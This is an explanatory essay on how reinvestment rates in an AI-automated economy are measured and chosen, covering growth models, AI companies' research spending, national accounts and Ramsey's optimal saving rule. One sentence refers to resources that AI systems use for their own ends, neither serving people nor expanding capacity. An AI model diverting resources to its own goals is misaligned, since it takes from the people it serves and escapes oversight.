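# Who should set the reinvestment rate of an economy run by AI systems

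## What the reinvestment rate is and why automation makes it matter more

The reinvestment rate of an economy is the share of its yearly income that goes into making the economy larger, through things like new factories, power stations, computer chips and research. The rest is consumed that year, on things like food, medical care and entertainment. Economists have long argued over how high the rate should be. The question matters more now because AI systems and robots may come to do most or all productive work, and the reinvestment rate would then affect the future far more than it does today.

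Suppose machines do all the work. The economy has 100 units of capital and produces 20 units a year after replacing worn-out capital. If people reinvest 40% of those 20 units, they consume 12 and add 8 to the capital stock. Next year they have 108 units of capital, which yield 21.6, and the economy keeps growing at 8% a year. If they reinvest 80%, they consume only 4 and the economy grows at 16%.

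| | Consumption, 40% reinvested | Consumption, 80% reinvested |
|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 12.0 | 4.0 |
| Year 10 | 25.9 | 17.6 |
| Year 20 | 55.9 | 77.8 |

The 80% path starts with a third of the 40% path's consumption and overtakes it in year 16. By then, people on the 80% path have consumed about 120 units less in total, which is six times everything the economy produced in year 0, and their total doesn't catch up until year 22. A seventy-year-old would probably vote for 40%, while someone born in year 10 would probably wish 80% had been chosen. Reinvesting 100% would give the fastest growth, 20% a year, but nobody would ever consume anything. The best rate must be lower than that, and the calculation for finding it comes later, under "Calculating a rate from a growth model".

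### The terms

Output is everything an economy produces in a year. *Capital in the 22nd Century* uses "capital" to mean everything productive besides labour, such as the chair and scissors in a barber's shop. In an automated economy, that would include data centres, robots and AI models. Consumption is everything people use now, including public services and free AI services. Investment is the output that goes into capital.

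Some investment only replaces capital that has worn out. If 5 of the example economy's 100 units of capital wear out each year, it has to produce 25 units to have a net output of 20 after replacement. The reinvestment rate (s) is the share of net output that enlarges productive capacity, and the net return (r) is net output per unit of capital, here 20% a year. Published investment rates usually look higher than s because they include replacement. A reinvestment rate of 40% means 8 new units plus 5 replacements, or 52% of the total output of 25, and a rate of 80% means 84%.

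### Why saving does less while machines need workers

In 1956, Robert Solow and Trevor Swan separately built the model that most economists still start from when they think about saving. Its main assumption is that capital has diminishing returns, because somebody has to operate it. Trammell's example is that a third hammer is less useful than the first two to someone with only two hands.

When a country starts to save more, it builds more machines per worker and output rises. But each additional machine adds less output than the last, while the cost of replacing worn-out machines grows in proportion to the stock. Eventually the higher saving is only enough to replace worn-out machines and keep capital per worker growing as fast as technology. From then on the country is richer than it would have been, but it grows no faster than before.

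Suppose capital receives a third of income, and each year technology improves by 2% and 5% of capital wears out. If a country permanently doubles its total investment from 20% to 40% of output, output per worker eventually ends up about 41% higher than it would have been. After decades of restraint, consumption ends up only about 6% higher, because people consume 60% of output instead of 80%.

US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and computers, according to the economist Charles Jones, whose observation is reported in the Conversable Economist blog post *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) explain why capital alone could not have raised this growth rate. While output depends on scarce labour, lasting growth requires technology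 that makes labour more productive, and in the developed world that technology has improved at roughly 2% a year.

### What changes when machines can do everything

In a fully automated economy, a new robot doesn't need a new worker to work with it, because another robot can do that job. In Trammell and Korinek's simplest model of this, output equals A × K + B × L, where K is capital, L is labour, and A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Because the two terms are added together, the millionth machine contributes as much output as the first, and the return on capital stays constant.

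Each year the capital stock K yields r × K in net output and people reinvest a fraction s of it, so capital grows by s × r × K, a growth rate of s × r. Economists call this the "AK" model, after the term that comes to dominate. Doubling the reinvestment rate therefore doubles the growth rate for as long as people maintain the higher rate. In the example, the 80% path has 4 times the output of the 40% path after 20 years and about 36 times as much after 50. In the country with workers, doubling investment produced a single gain of 41%.

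Workers' share of income also falls. Trammell writes that capital's share of income in developed countries has historically stayed between 20% and 40% because production needed both machines and workers. Suppose human work added another 20 units a year to the example economy and workers spent all of it. Labour would begin with half of all income. Twenty years later it would have 18% if owners reinvested 40% of the machines' output, and 5% if they reinvested 80%. Wages never fall in this example, though Trammell and Korinek think that in practice they could rise or fall. Labour's share shrinks because the rest of the economy grows faster than wages, which is why it matters so much who owns the machines (discussed in "Leaving the decision to owners").

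Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) reaches the same result with a different model, in which AI can do any kind of work if it has enough computing power (compute). Output ends up growing at the same rate as compute, and labour's share of income goes to zero. People still earn a positive wage, because a person who does a job frees up the compute that the job would otherwise have used. But Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, and in a fully automated economy the reinvestment rate would largely determine that growth. *Discussion*, a reply by Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), points out this gap and urges economists to model the production of compute as a choice.

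### Which assumptions this needs, and who doubts them

The formula s × r holds only if machines can do all the work that growth depends on, including making more machines. The return on capital must also not fall as capital accumulates, so nothing in fixed supply can be limiting production. Thompson and colleagues name minerals, space and energy as possible limits. Trammell and Korinek accept that a fixed factor such as land would restore Solow's result in principle, but think it would make little practical difference while natural resources receive less than 5% of income. The section "Adjusting for catastrophe, rivalry and limits to growth" covers these limits.

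The more serious doubt is how much output rises when machines take over only some of the work. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a chain of essential tasks, in which more of one task cannot make up for a shortage of another. They call the scarce tasks "weak links". If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share x of income, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − x))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where σ measures how easily one task can stand in for another. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 and put all cognitive work at roughly a third of the economy, so infinite productivity at cognitive work would raise output by just under a fifth.

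They also consider what happens if people always do 5% of tasks. Perfect automation of the other 95% multiplies output by about 3.6, and after that growth slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which they put at 0.5% a year. Capital's share of income eventually falls to zero, the reverse of the AK result. A government that had held consumption down for decades in the hope of 16% growth would have sacrificed that consumption for far less growth than it expected.

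These results depend heavily on σ. If σ is 0.75, the same automation of cognitive work multiplies output by more than three. The model's historical estimates are fragile too. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when, and concluded that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum drops to 0.1 percentage points.

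Much of the disagreement is about whether the rest of the economy could do without the tasks left to people. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, without which growth stalls or the price of the work soars, from supplementary work, which can stay fixed while everything else expands. He expects machines to take over all the bottleneck work and leave people some of the rest, perhaps crafts or hospitality. Jones and Tonetti suggest that work such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten and playing professional sport may stay human for decades. Thompson and colleagues agree about sport but point out that growth could continue anyway if machines can do a set of tasks sufficient to sustain it.

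That point seems right, and it favours the AK model in the long run. Sport may always need people, but a shortage of footballers doesn't stop anyone from building a chip factory. A shortage of electricians does, but a good enough robot could learn their job. The weak-links argument gives much better support to the claim that faster growth will be delayed. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth won't speed up until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. He and Tonetti project that growth will reach only 2.5% a year by 2075 if past patterns continue, but will approach 10% by 2040 if machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry have.

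Trammell and Korinek describe an intermediate case, in which machines can build machines unaided but consumer goods and services still need people. In one version, capital and labour keep fixed shares of income from consumer goods, and consumption growth equals capital's share times the growth rate of capital. With a capital share of one third, 8% growth in capital gives consumption growth of 2.7%, and 16% gives 5.3%. Reinvesting more still raises growth permanently, but it raises consumption growth by much less than the table above suggests.

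The 20% return is also a round number. Jones and Tonetti's figures for the United States imply a return nearer 12%. In their figures, capital receives 42% of business income, the capital stock is worth about two and a half years of output, and 5% of it wears out each year. At a 12% return, the 80% path wouldn't overtake the 40% path until year 25. Better technology could raise the return. If A keeps rising, growth speeds up from year to year, and the choice of reinvestment rate matters even more.

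Current statistics don't show which model applies. The US labor share was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, 2026), down from 66.2% in late 1960 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). In the third quarter it was 1.6% lower than a year earlier (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm Business Sector* data series, 2026). Full automation would lower the labor share, but so would other things, and the decline began long before modern AI. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the recent productivity gains also predate AI (Roytburg, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, 2026). Stronger evidence of full automation would be a steady return on capital while capital per worker rises quickly, which Solow's model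 rules out unless technology improves just as fast.

### What the rate is, what it should be, and who may set it

Today the reinvestment rate is the combined result of many separate choices, and no one sets it. Firms decide how much profit to spend on equipment and research, households decide how much to save, and governments decide how much to tax, borrow and build.

Automation can change the reinvestment rate a great deal without anyone intending it. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) models an economy in which workers, owners of ordinary capital and owners of AI labour each save a fixed fraction of their income. Suppose that workers save 10% and both kinds of owner save 50%. If workers receive 12 of the 20 units of net output and owners receive 8, the economy reinvests 26%. If automation shifts the split to 2 and 18, it reinvests 46%,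 though no one's saving habits have changed. Automation could also lower the rate, if owners save less than workers. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live on wages save less than people who live on capital, but also models in which retirees, who are keen to spend, own most of the capital.

Edhan and Hellman call the point where savings from machine income alone can fund further automation "breakaway". Before that point, automation may still need workers' savings, and if it cuts wages too quickly it can reduce its own funding. After breakaway, the number of machines would keep growing even if workers stopped saving.

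People who argue about the reinvestment rate often confuse what it is, what it should be, and who may set it. The actual rate can be measured, but a figure of 26% is no evidence that 26% is a good rate or that the public wants it, since nobody chose it. The right rate depends on forecasts of the return on investment and on how much weight people living now should give to people living later. If an economist or an AI system correctly worked out that 60% would be best, others would have a reason to listen, but the economist or AI system wouldn't gain the authority to impose that rate. A parliament with the authority to set the rate could still choose one that leaves nearly everyone worse off.

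## Measuring how much AI output is reinvested now

Measuring the current reinvestment rate takes simple arithmetic, but whoever does it has to make some choices first. They have to decide whose output to measure, which spending enlarges productive capacity, and how fast existing capital loses value. The formula is then

s = (I − D) / (Y − D)

where I is total investment in a year, D is depreciation (the value that capital loses through wear or obsolescence) and Y is total output. In the example economy, (13 − 5) / (25 − 5) gives the 40% rate.

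A firm's output is its sales, plus anything it makes for its own use, minus what it buys from other firms. AI research is something a firm makes for its own use, because a company that trains a model builds itself a productive asset. Company accountants usually deduct research as a cost in the year the firm pays for it, but the statisticians who compile US GDP count it as investment.

The two methods can give very different results for the same firm. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It had no profit to reinvest by the accountants' method, but it reinvested very roughly 45% of its output by the statisticians' method, as calculated below. Its net loss of $80.7 billion is irrelevant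 here because $72.4 billion of that came from revaluing financial instruments such as convertible notes.

### What counts as reinvestment

A useful test of whether spending is reinvestment is whether it leaves the AI company with something new at the end of the year. Training a model passes this test, but answering a user's question leaves the company with nothing new, so it counts as serving users. Failed experiments should also count as reinvestment because they are part of the cost of finding what works. They are a large part of that cost. The research group Epoch AI estimates, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), that most of the research computing at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, went to research and experiments in 2024 rather than to final training runs.

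However, serving users isn't always consumption. In the year to September 2026, 74% of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who each spent at least $100,000, according to Sacra's company profile *Anthropic*. Nearly all of those customers must be organisations. If one of them uses Claude to design a factory, a country's statisticians should count Claude's answers as part of that investment. Measuring one firm's reinvestment is simpler, because it only requires knowing what the firm kept for itself.

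Adding investment in chips to investment in research can count the same spending twice. If a $30,000 chip wears out during a year of research, a country might record $30,000 of investment in the chip and another $30,000 in the research. Subtracting the chip's depreciation gives the correct net figure of $30,000.

How long chips last also matters. A firm that buys $60 billion of chips loses $20 billion a year if they last three years and $10 billion if they last six. Chip lifespan makes little difference while the stock grows quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. Even if a quarter of the chips in use at the start of that year had failed, replacing them would have taken only a ninth of purchases. If the stock stopped growing, all purchases would be replacements.

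AI models lose value even faster. They don't wear out, but customers move to better ones. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models that are at most six months old (Azhar 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*).

Free services are consumption, though they have no price and so barely appear in a firm's sales. The simplest solution is to value them at what they cost to provide, but this is hard for outsiders because published estimates often combine free and paying users. For example, Epoch AI estimated that running OpenAI's GPT-5 for both groups cost $4 billion over the period it studied.

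Safety research is harder to classify. Some of it makes a model reliable enough to sell, which enlarges capacity, and some prevents disasters, which is closer to maintenance. It probably makes sense to count it as reinvestment but report it on its own line, especially if the figure will have legal consequences, because a company could comply with a cap on reinvestment by cutting only safety research.

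Resources that AI systems use for their own ends also need to be counted separately, because they neither serve people now nor expand capacity (see "Turning the decision into taxes, funds and payout rules").

### Leading AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so their computing bills give a rough measure of what they reinvest. The table below counts only computing and ignores depreciation for now. Output is therefore revenue minus the cost of computing that serves users. (Research computing cancels out, because the research adds to output what the computing bought for it subtracts.)

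| $ billion | Revenue | Computing to serve users | Computing for research | Research as share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 228% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 13.07 | 6.05 | 10.59 | 151% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 16.3 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 45% |

Epoch AI estimated the 2025 figures for Anthropic from press reports. OpenAI's figures cover its payments to Microsoft and come from audited accounts that Zitron obtained (*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, 2026). For 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of an $8.9 billion computing bill went to research and less than a third to serving customers. The table uses an assumed split of one third for customers and the rest for research.

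Anthropic's reinvestment rate fell from 228% to 45% because its revenue grew much faster than its spending on research computing, which was running at nearly three times the 2025 pace. Meanwhile, research rose from 60% to about 67% of its computing bill. Using that share as the reinvestment rate would wrongly suggest that Anthropic was reinvesting more of its output.

Smaller companies can have much higher rates. By the same method, Epoch AI's figures for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, imply that each spent roughly ten times its output on research computing in 2025.

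OpenAI's payments to Microsoft imply that 64% of its computing bill went to research in 2025, but Epoch AI thinks about half did. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's cloud spending at $16.3 billion. If half of that went to research, OpenAI's reinvestment rate was 166% rather than 151%, so by either estimate it reinvested more than it produced.

OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research, including staff as well as computing. Counting the $8.59 billion of non-computing costs in both investment and output lowers its rate to 123%. Anthropic's true rate for 2026 is probably above 45%, because the table leaves out purchases other than computing. The company had about $8 billion of other costs in the half-year. If half of that went to outside suppliers, the rate would be 64%.

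Depreciation changes the figures again. Suppose that each period's research makes the previous period's worthless, which is a harsh assumption but not an absurd one given how quickly customers change models. Anthropic spent perhaps $2.7 billion on research computing in the second half of 2025. Subtracting that as depreciation from both investment and output lowers its 2026 rate from 45% to 31%. OpenAI spent about $4 billion on training and research computing in 2024, according to Epoch AI, and subtracting that raises its 2025 rate from 151% to 218%. The rate rises whenever a firm invests more than it produces, because subtracting the same amount from both numbers then increases their ratio. For a young company, a regulator would do better to publish investment, depreciation and output separately than to rely on one percentage.

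Even the revenue an AI company records depends on its contracts. Microsoft and other cloud companies also sell access to AI models that they host. Until 2026 OpenAI recorded only 20% of the revenue from such sales and paid for none of the computing, whereas Anthropic records all the revenue and pays for the computing. Epoch AI thinks these differences could change its estimates of the two companies' computing by around 10 to 25%.

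### The AI industry

The companies that own the data centres invest far more than the companies that train the models. *X-raying OpenAI's unit economics*, an early 2026 newsletter, reports that the largest technology firms committed $650 billion to capital spending for 2026. That is about 2% of US GDP of just over $30 trillion. The $650 billion overstates American AI investment, because some of it pays for warehouses and offices and some is spent abroad.

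AI sales are much smaller than capital spending. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and $33.2 billion over the first nine months (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), so it should reach about $50 billion for the year. If OpenAI's revenue is about the same, the two companies will take in about $100 billion, less than a sixth of the capital spending.

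The industry's reinvestment rate depends on which companies it includes. These round numbers treat all $650 billion as AI investment and ignore depreciation, electricity and other companies' AI sales. If the industry consists of AI developers and data-centre owners, it sells $100 billion of services and buys $650 billion of capital from others, so its rate is 650%. If it also includes the chipmakers and builders, it produces $750 billion and keeps $650 billion, so its rate is 87%. Both figures are valid, so anyone who wants to limit "the AI industry" to a certain rate has to say which companies they mean.

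Adding developers' computing bills to data-centre owners' capital spending would count many chips twice. Anthropic's computing bill of $9.9 billion in the third quarter, for example, was largely income for cloud companies, which use such income to buy chips.

Payouts to shareholders used to be larger relative to this investment. In 2024 Alphabet, which owns Google, spent about $62 billion on share buybacks and $7 billion on dividends, against capital spending of about $53 billion. By June 2026 Google was planning to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Payouts aren't the same as consumption, though. A pension fund may use a dividend to buy shares in another company, and the money becomes consumption only when somebody spends it on goods or services.

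### How an industry can reinvest more than it earns

A rate above 100% means that somebody outside the industry is paying for some of its investment. Suppose the AI industry in the example economy produces 2 of the 20 units of net output and invests 3 units more than it needs for replacement. Its rate is 150%, and the extra unit comes from investors who earned it elsewhere. The whole economy's reinvestment rate rises by 5 percentage points if they would otherwise have spent that unit on holidays, but doesn't change if they would have built flats with it. High investment in AI is therefore weak evidence that a society is consuming less.

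OpenAI depends heavily on outside money. In 2025 it had operating costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13 billion. It was on track to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026) reports that a July presentation to investors included a computing target of $856 billion, up from $600 billion in February, and projected cash losses of $278 billion.

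Anthropic has raised more money than it has needed so far. By October 2026 it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of the year, so customers were paying for its research. In November it planned to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026), which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. This money counts as reinvestment only once Anthropic uses it to build something.

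Promises to spend don't count as reinvestment yet either. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, which Nolan connects mostly with computing and infrastructure. But Sacra reports that only $69.8 billion falls due in the year after September 2026 and about half of the total after 2030. Comparing the whole $895 billion with one year's revenue would make Anthropic's reinvestment rate look many times higher than it is.

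### Countries

National accounts are the best source for measuring the rate because they already exclude most double counting between firms. These are approximate shares of GDP in 2024, from official US and Chinese statistics.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Household consumption | 68% | 40% |
| Government consumption | 13% | 17% |
| Investment, including replacement | 22% | 40% |
| Exports minus imports | −3% | 3% |

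China appears to invest a little less than twice as large a share of its output as the United States. The gap is much wider after subtracting depreciation. US depreciation is about 16% of GDP and net investment is 6%, so the United States reinvests about 7% of the output that remains. China's depreciation is less certain. Its reinvestment rate is 29% if depreciation is 15% of GDP and 25% if depreciation is 20%, which is about four times the US rate. Policy accounts for much of the difference (see "Giving the decision to voters, governments or trustees").

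The example economy's 40% would show up in official statistics as 52%, so it isn't equivalent to China's 40%. Neither country comes close to 52%.

Some economists think Chinese statisticians understate household consumption, partly by undervaluing the housing that homeowners provide for themselves. Statisticians in both countries count public school teachers' salaries as government consumption, though education makes future workers more productive. That convention makes today's reinvestment look lower than it is, but it would matter less in a fully automated economy, where output would no longer depend on people's skills.

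The United States also relies on outside finance, on a much larger scale than any AI company does. It uses about 3% more than it produces, and foreigners lend or invest the difference. Without that money, it would have to consume or invest less. The world as a whole has no outsiders to borrow from, so its reinvestment rate cannot exceed 100%.

AI investment may raise America's gross investment rate for much longer than its net rate. Suppose firms spend an extra 2% of GDP every year on data-centre equipment that lasts five years. In the first year, nearly all of that spending adds to capacity. From the sixth year on, all of it replaces old equipment. Official gross investment would still be 2 percentage points of GDP higher than before, but the net reinvestment rate would be roughly back where it started.

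## Calculating a rate from a growth model

Statistics can show that an economy reinvests 7% or 40% of its output, but not whether it should. In the example economy, if people move from the 40% path to the 80% path, they consume 8 units less this year and are richer from year 16 onwards. Deciding whether to move requires a way to weigh the loss against the gain. Most economists use a method that goes back to the British mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey, who asked in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) how much of its income a nation should save.

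Ramsey was 25 at the time, and economists mostly ignored his paper for thirty years. David Cass and Tjalling Koopmans extended the model in the 1960s. According to Attanasio's *Frank Ramsey's A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, a very similar model is now a basic tool of macroeconomics.

### Ramsey's problem

Ramsey's problem can be stated as the choice of an imagined planner who divides the whole economy's net output between consumption and reinvestment each year. Consumption gives people wellbeing that year, and reinvestment increases later output. The planner adds up the wellbeing of every year, however distant, and chooses the plan with the highest total.

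To make this manageable, Ramsey assumed that the population keeps the same size and tastes, no disaster destroys what people have saved, and no later generation squanders it. He thought his most serious omission was the possibility of wars and earthquakes, which is added back in "Adjusting for catastrophe, rivalry and limits to growth". He also ignored distribution, so 12 units of consumption count the same whether everyone shares them or one family takes 11. That omission matters more when a few people might own most of the machines.

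For part of the paper, Ramsey also assumed, for simplicity, that capital always earns the same return however much of it there is. This assumption suits an automated economy better than it suited Britain in 1928, because full automation would make it roughly true, as in the AK model. Ramsey had to weigh the unpleasantness of work against the income from it, which is unnecessary when machines do the work.

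In symbols, with C for consumption, the capital stock K grows by whatever people don't consume:

yearly change in K = r × K − C

The planner chooses consumption in every future year t to make this total as large as possible:

W = sum over all years of U(C) × e^(−ρt)

U(C) is the wellbeing people get from consuming C in a year, and e^(−ρt) shrinks it more the further away the year is. The Greek letter ρ (rho) is the rate of pure time preference, which discounts wellbeing only because it comes later. If ρ is 4% a year, wellbeing 17 years away counts about half as much as wellbeing now. Ramsey thought ρ should be zero but also worked out the case where it is positive. He explained why ρ has to be constant. If people discounted the next fifty years more steeply than the years after that, their descendants would discount those later years more steeply once they were near, and would want to change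 the plan.

Wellbeing rises with consumption, but by less and less. The usual formula is U(C) = C^(1−η)/(1−η), or the logarithm of C when η = 1. The curvature, η (eta), measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When consumption doubles, an extra unit loses half its value if η is 1 and three quarters of its value if η is 2. This section takes ρ and η as given, and the next discusses which values are defensible.

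### The Keynes–Ramsey rule

No small change can improve the best possible plan. Testing one particular small change is enough to find out how fast consumption should grow.

Suppose people consume one unit less this year, invest it, and consume the proceeds next year, where a unit is small compared with total consumption. They lose C^(−η) of wellbeing this year, which is the value of one more unit to people who consume C. Next year they have 1 + r extra units, each worth C₁^(−η), where C₁ is next year's consumption. The planner divides this gain by 1 + ρ because it comes a year later.

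If the gain were larger than the loss, the planner should have saved more. If it were smaller, the planner should have saved less. In the best plan the two are equal:

C^(−η) = (1 + r) × C₁^(−η) / (1 + ρ)

Moving the consumption terms to one side gives (C₁/C)^η = (1 + r)/(1 + ρ). When the rates are small, the left side is close to 1 + η × growth and the right side is close to 1 + r − ρ. Therefore

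growth of consumption = (r − ρ)/η

Economists call this the Keynes–Ramsey rule. The approximation becomes exact if people adjust their consumption continuously instead of once a year.

Consumption should grow faster when the return r is higher, because saving earns more. It should grow more slowly when the planner is more impatient (a higher ρ) or when η is higher, because extra consumption then adds less to the welfare of people who will already be rich. With r = 20%, ρ = 4% and η = 2, consumption should grow by 8% a year.

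The rule can also be written as r = ρ + η × growth. The right-hand side is the social discount rate, the yearly rate at which a government marks down future consumption. Dasgupta (2008) argues in *Discounting climate change* that governments should derive this rate from growth forecasts and a view of fair distribution, because it is neither a basic ethical fact nor something they can observe directly in financial markets.

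In an automated economy, a government has to work out the discount rate and the reinvestment rate together, because each depends on the other. With ρ = 4%, η = 1 and growth of 2% a year, the social discount rate is 6%. A government could easily make the mistake of continuing to use 6%, in which case it would approve every investment that earns 20% and end up reinvesting everything. But heavy reinvestment would raise growth, and at 16% growth the correct discount rate would be 20%.

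### From the rule to a reinvestment rate

In an AK economy that reinvests a constant share of its output, consumption grows at s × r. Setting that equal to (r − ρ)/η gives the best reinvestment rate:

s = (r − ρ)/(η × r)

The Keynes–Ramsey rule fixes how fast consumption should grow but not where it should start. With ρ = 4% and η = 2, the formula gives s = 40% and a starting consumption of 12 units. Suppose the planner starts at 13 instead and lets consumption grow by the same 8% a year. This path satisfies the rule every year, but the economy runs out of capital after about 21 years. If the planner starts at 11, capital outgrows consumption, and after 50 years people consume less than 2% of what the economy produces. They could have consumed more in every year by starting at 12.

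Economists exclude the second kind of plan with a transversality condition, which requires the value of the capital stock, measured in today's wellbeing, to shrink towards zero over time. If the planner starts at 12 units, that value falls by 12% a year. If the planner starts at 11, it settles at a positive level, because the economy keeps accumulating capital that nobody will ever consume. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019), the condition means that capital and consumption in the AK economy must grow at the same rate, so the reinvestment rate stays constant.

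These are the results for the example economy.

| Pure time preference (ρ) | Curvature (η) | Growth a year | Reinvestment rate (s) | Consumption in year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1 | 16% | 80% | 4 |
| 4% | 2 | 8% | 40% | 12 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 19.9% | 99.5% | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 2 | about 10% | about 50% | 10 |

The 80% and 40% paths are therefore both "optimal". Two planners could agree about the return, the technology and the weight due to future people, and still choose one path each, because one thinks extra consumption loses value twice as fast as the other does. No better forecast would settle that disagreement. (If people could change their consumption only once a year, the first two rates would be about 77% and 37%.)

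The table also suggests that curvature matters more than impatience when returns are high. The formula can be rewritten as s = (1 − ρ/r)/η, so s approaches 1/η as r rises far above ρ. In the example, cutting ρ from 4% to nearly zero raises the rate from 40% to about 50% if η is 2, while raising η from 1 to 2 halves the rate whatever the value of ρ.

Economists are more used to the opposite case. In their work on climate change, William Nordhaus and Nicholas Stern both used a curvature of 1, but Nordhaus set ρ at 3% and Stern at 0.1%. With a return of 5%, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calculates a saving rate of 40% from Nordhaus's values and 98% from Stern's. With a return of 20%, the same values give 85% and 99.5%, so the gap shrinks from 58 percentage points to about 15. William Cline's values, a curvature of 1.5 and a ρ of 0, give 67% at either return.

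Because of the same fraction, a planner who is badly wrong about the return will be only moderately wrong about the best reinvestment rate, though badly wrong about growth. With ρ = 4% and η = 2, the best rate is 30% if the return is 10%, 40% if it is 20% and 45% if it is 40%.

Impatience can still matter a great deal to people living now. When η = 1, consumption equals ρ × K, whatever the return is. A planner with ρ = 4% sets a rate of 80% and gives people 4 units this year. One with ρ = 0.1% sets a rate of 99.5% and gives them a tenth of a unit, one-fortieth as much. When η = 2, the same change in ρ lowers consumption only from 12 units to 10. Impatience therefore has little effect on current consumption only if η is well above 1.

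Hardly anyone would accept a tenth of a unit, which is a reason to doubt the values that led to it. In *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, Koopmans (1975) thought that economists shouldn't settle discounting entirely in advance, since most decision makers first want to know what an objective will make them do. This seems like good advice, though somebody who adjusts η until the formula returns the rate they already wanted has learned nothing from the calculation. Showing voters or legislators the whole table, including the results nobody likes, is some protection against such adjustment.

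### Ramsey's own answer

Ramsey's preferred method used no discounting. Without it, total wellbeing over an endless future can be infinite under many different plans, so the totals can't be used to choose between them. He therefore assumed that wellbeing has a ceiling, which he called bliss. The planner minimises the total shortfall from bliss instead of maximising total wellbeing. That shortfall can be finite if people approach bliss fast enough.

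John Maynard Keynes gave him a simple way of finding the answer. Suppose a nation is saving £300 a year and saves £1 less. It will take 1/300 of a year longer to get to where it was going, so its whole approach to bliss is late by that much. It therefore swaps 1/300 of a year of bliss for 1/300 of a year at its present level of wellbeing. In the best plan, this loss exactly equals the pleasure of spending the extra £1. Multiplying both sides by 300 gives Ramsey's rule: saving times the value of an extra pound equals bliss minus current wellbeing. (Keynes's argument doesn't work once the planner discounts the future, so the version of the rule that economists use today relies on the reasoning in the previous subsections.)

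Ramsey illustrated the rule with made-up wellbeing scores for families with different incomes.

| Family income spent in a year | Wellbeing |
|---|---|
| £150 | 2 |
| £200 | 3 |
| £300 | 4 |
| £500 | 5 |
| £1,000 | 6 |
| £2,000 | 7 |
| £5,000 | 8 (bliss) |

He concluded that a family with an income of £500 should save about £300 of it. If the family spends £200, its wellbeing is 3, which is 5 short of bliss. A curve fitted through the scores around £200 gives an extra pound a value of about 1/60. Dividing 5 by 1/60 gives savings of £300, and adding the £200 spent gives the full £500.

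Ramsey remarked that a saving rate of 60% was far more than anyone would normally suggest. The formula for the AK economy gives a similar rate. When ρ is zero, the formula reduces to s = 1/η, and Ramsey's scores imply a curvature of about 1.6 at £200, so s is about 62%. The two rates agree because, as Ramsey noticed, the amount a nation should save out of a given income doesn't depend on the current interest rate when there is no discounting. A family in 1928 and a society of robots should save the same share if they value extra consumption in the same way, even though the robots would make that society rich much sooner.

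Ramsey also derived the general case, with discounting and constant curvature, and found that people should save a constant proportion of their "unearned income", meaning income from capital. In a fully automated economy all income comes from capital, so his result applies to all output.

### Where the method breaks down

The formula can give a rate of 100% or more, and then there is no best plan. The simplest case is ρ = 0 and η = 1, which gives s = 100%. A nation that always reinvested at this rate would never consume anything.

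Economists say that one plan "overtakes" another if its running total of wellbeing eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. This ranks plans even when the totals are infinite. With logarithmic wellbeing and no discounting, people consume only 0.2 units at first under a 99% reinvestment rate, against 4 units under an 80% rate. But yearly consumption is higher at 99% from about year 79, and the running total of wellbeing is higher from about year 158. A rate of 99.9% overtakes 99% after roughly 2,560 years. For every rate below 100%, some higher rate overtakes it. But 100%, the rate these improvements approach, is the worst of all because it leaves people nothing to consume.

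Shiell (2005) reports in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model* that Koopmans found a similar difficulty in a different model and named it "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". Capital has diminishing returns in Koopmans's model, so its returns alone don't make postponing consumption worthwhile. The difficulty comes from population growth. If the planner counts every person equally, it is always better to hold the splurge later, when more people can share it.

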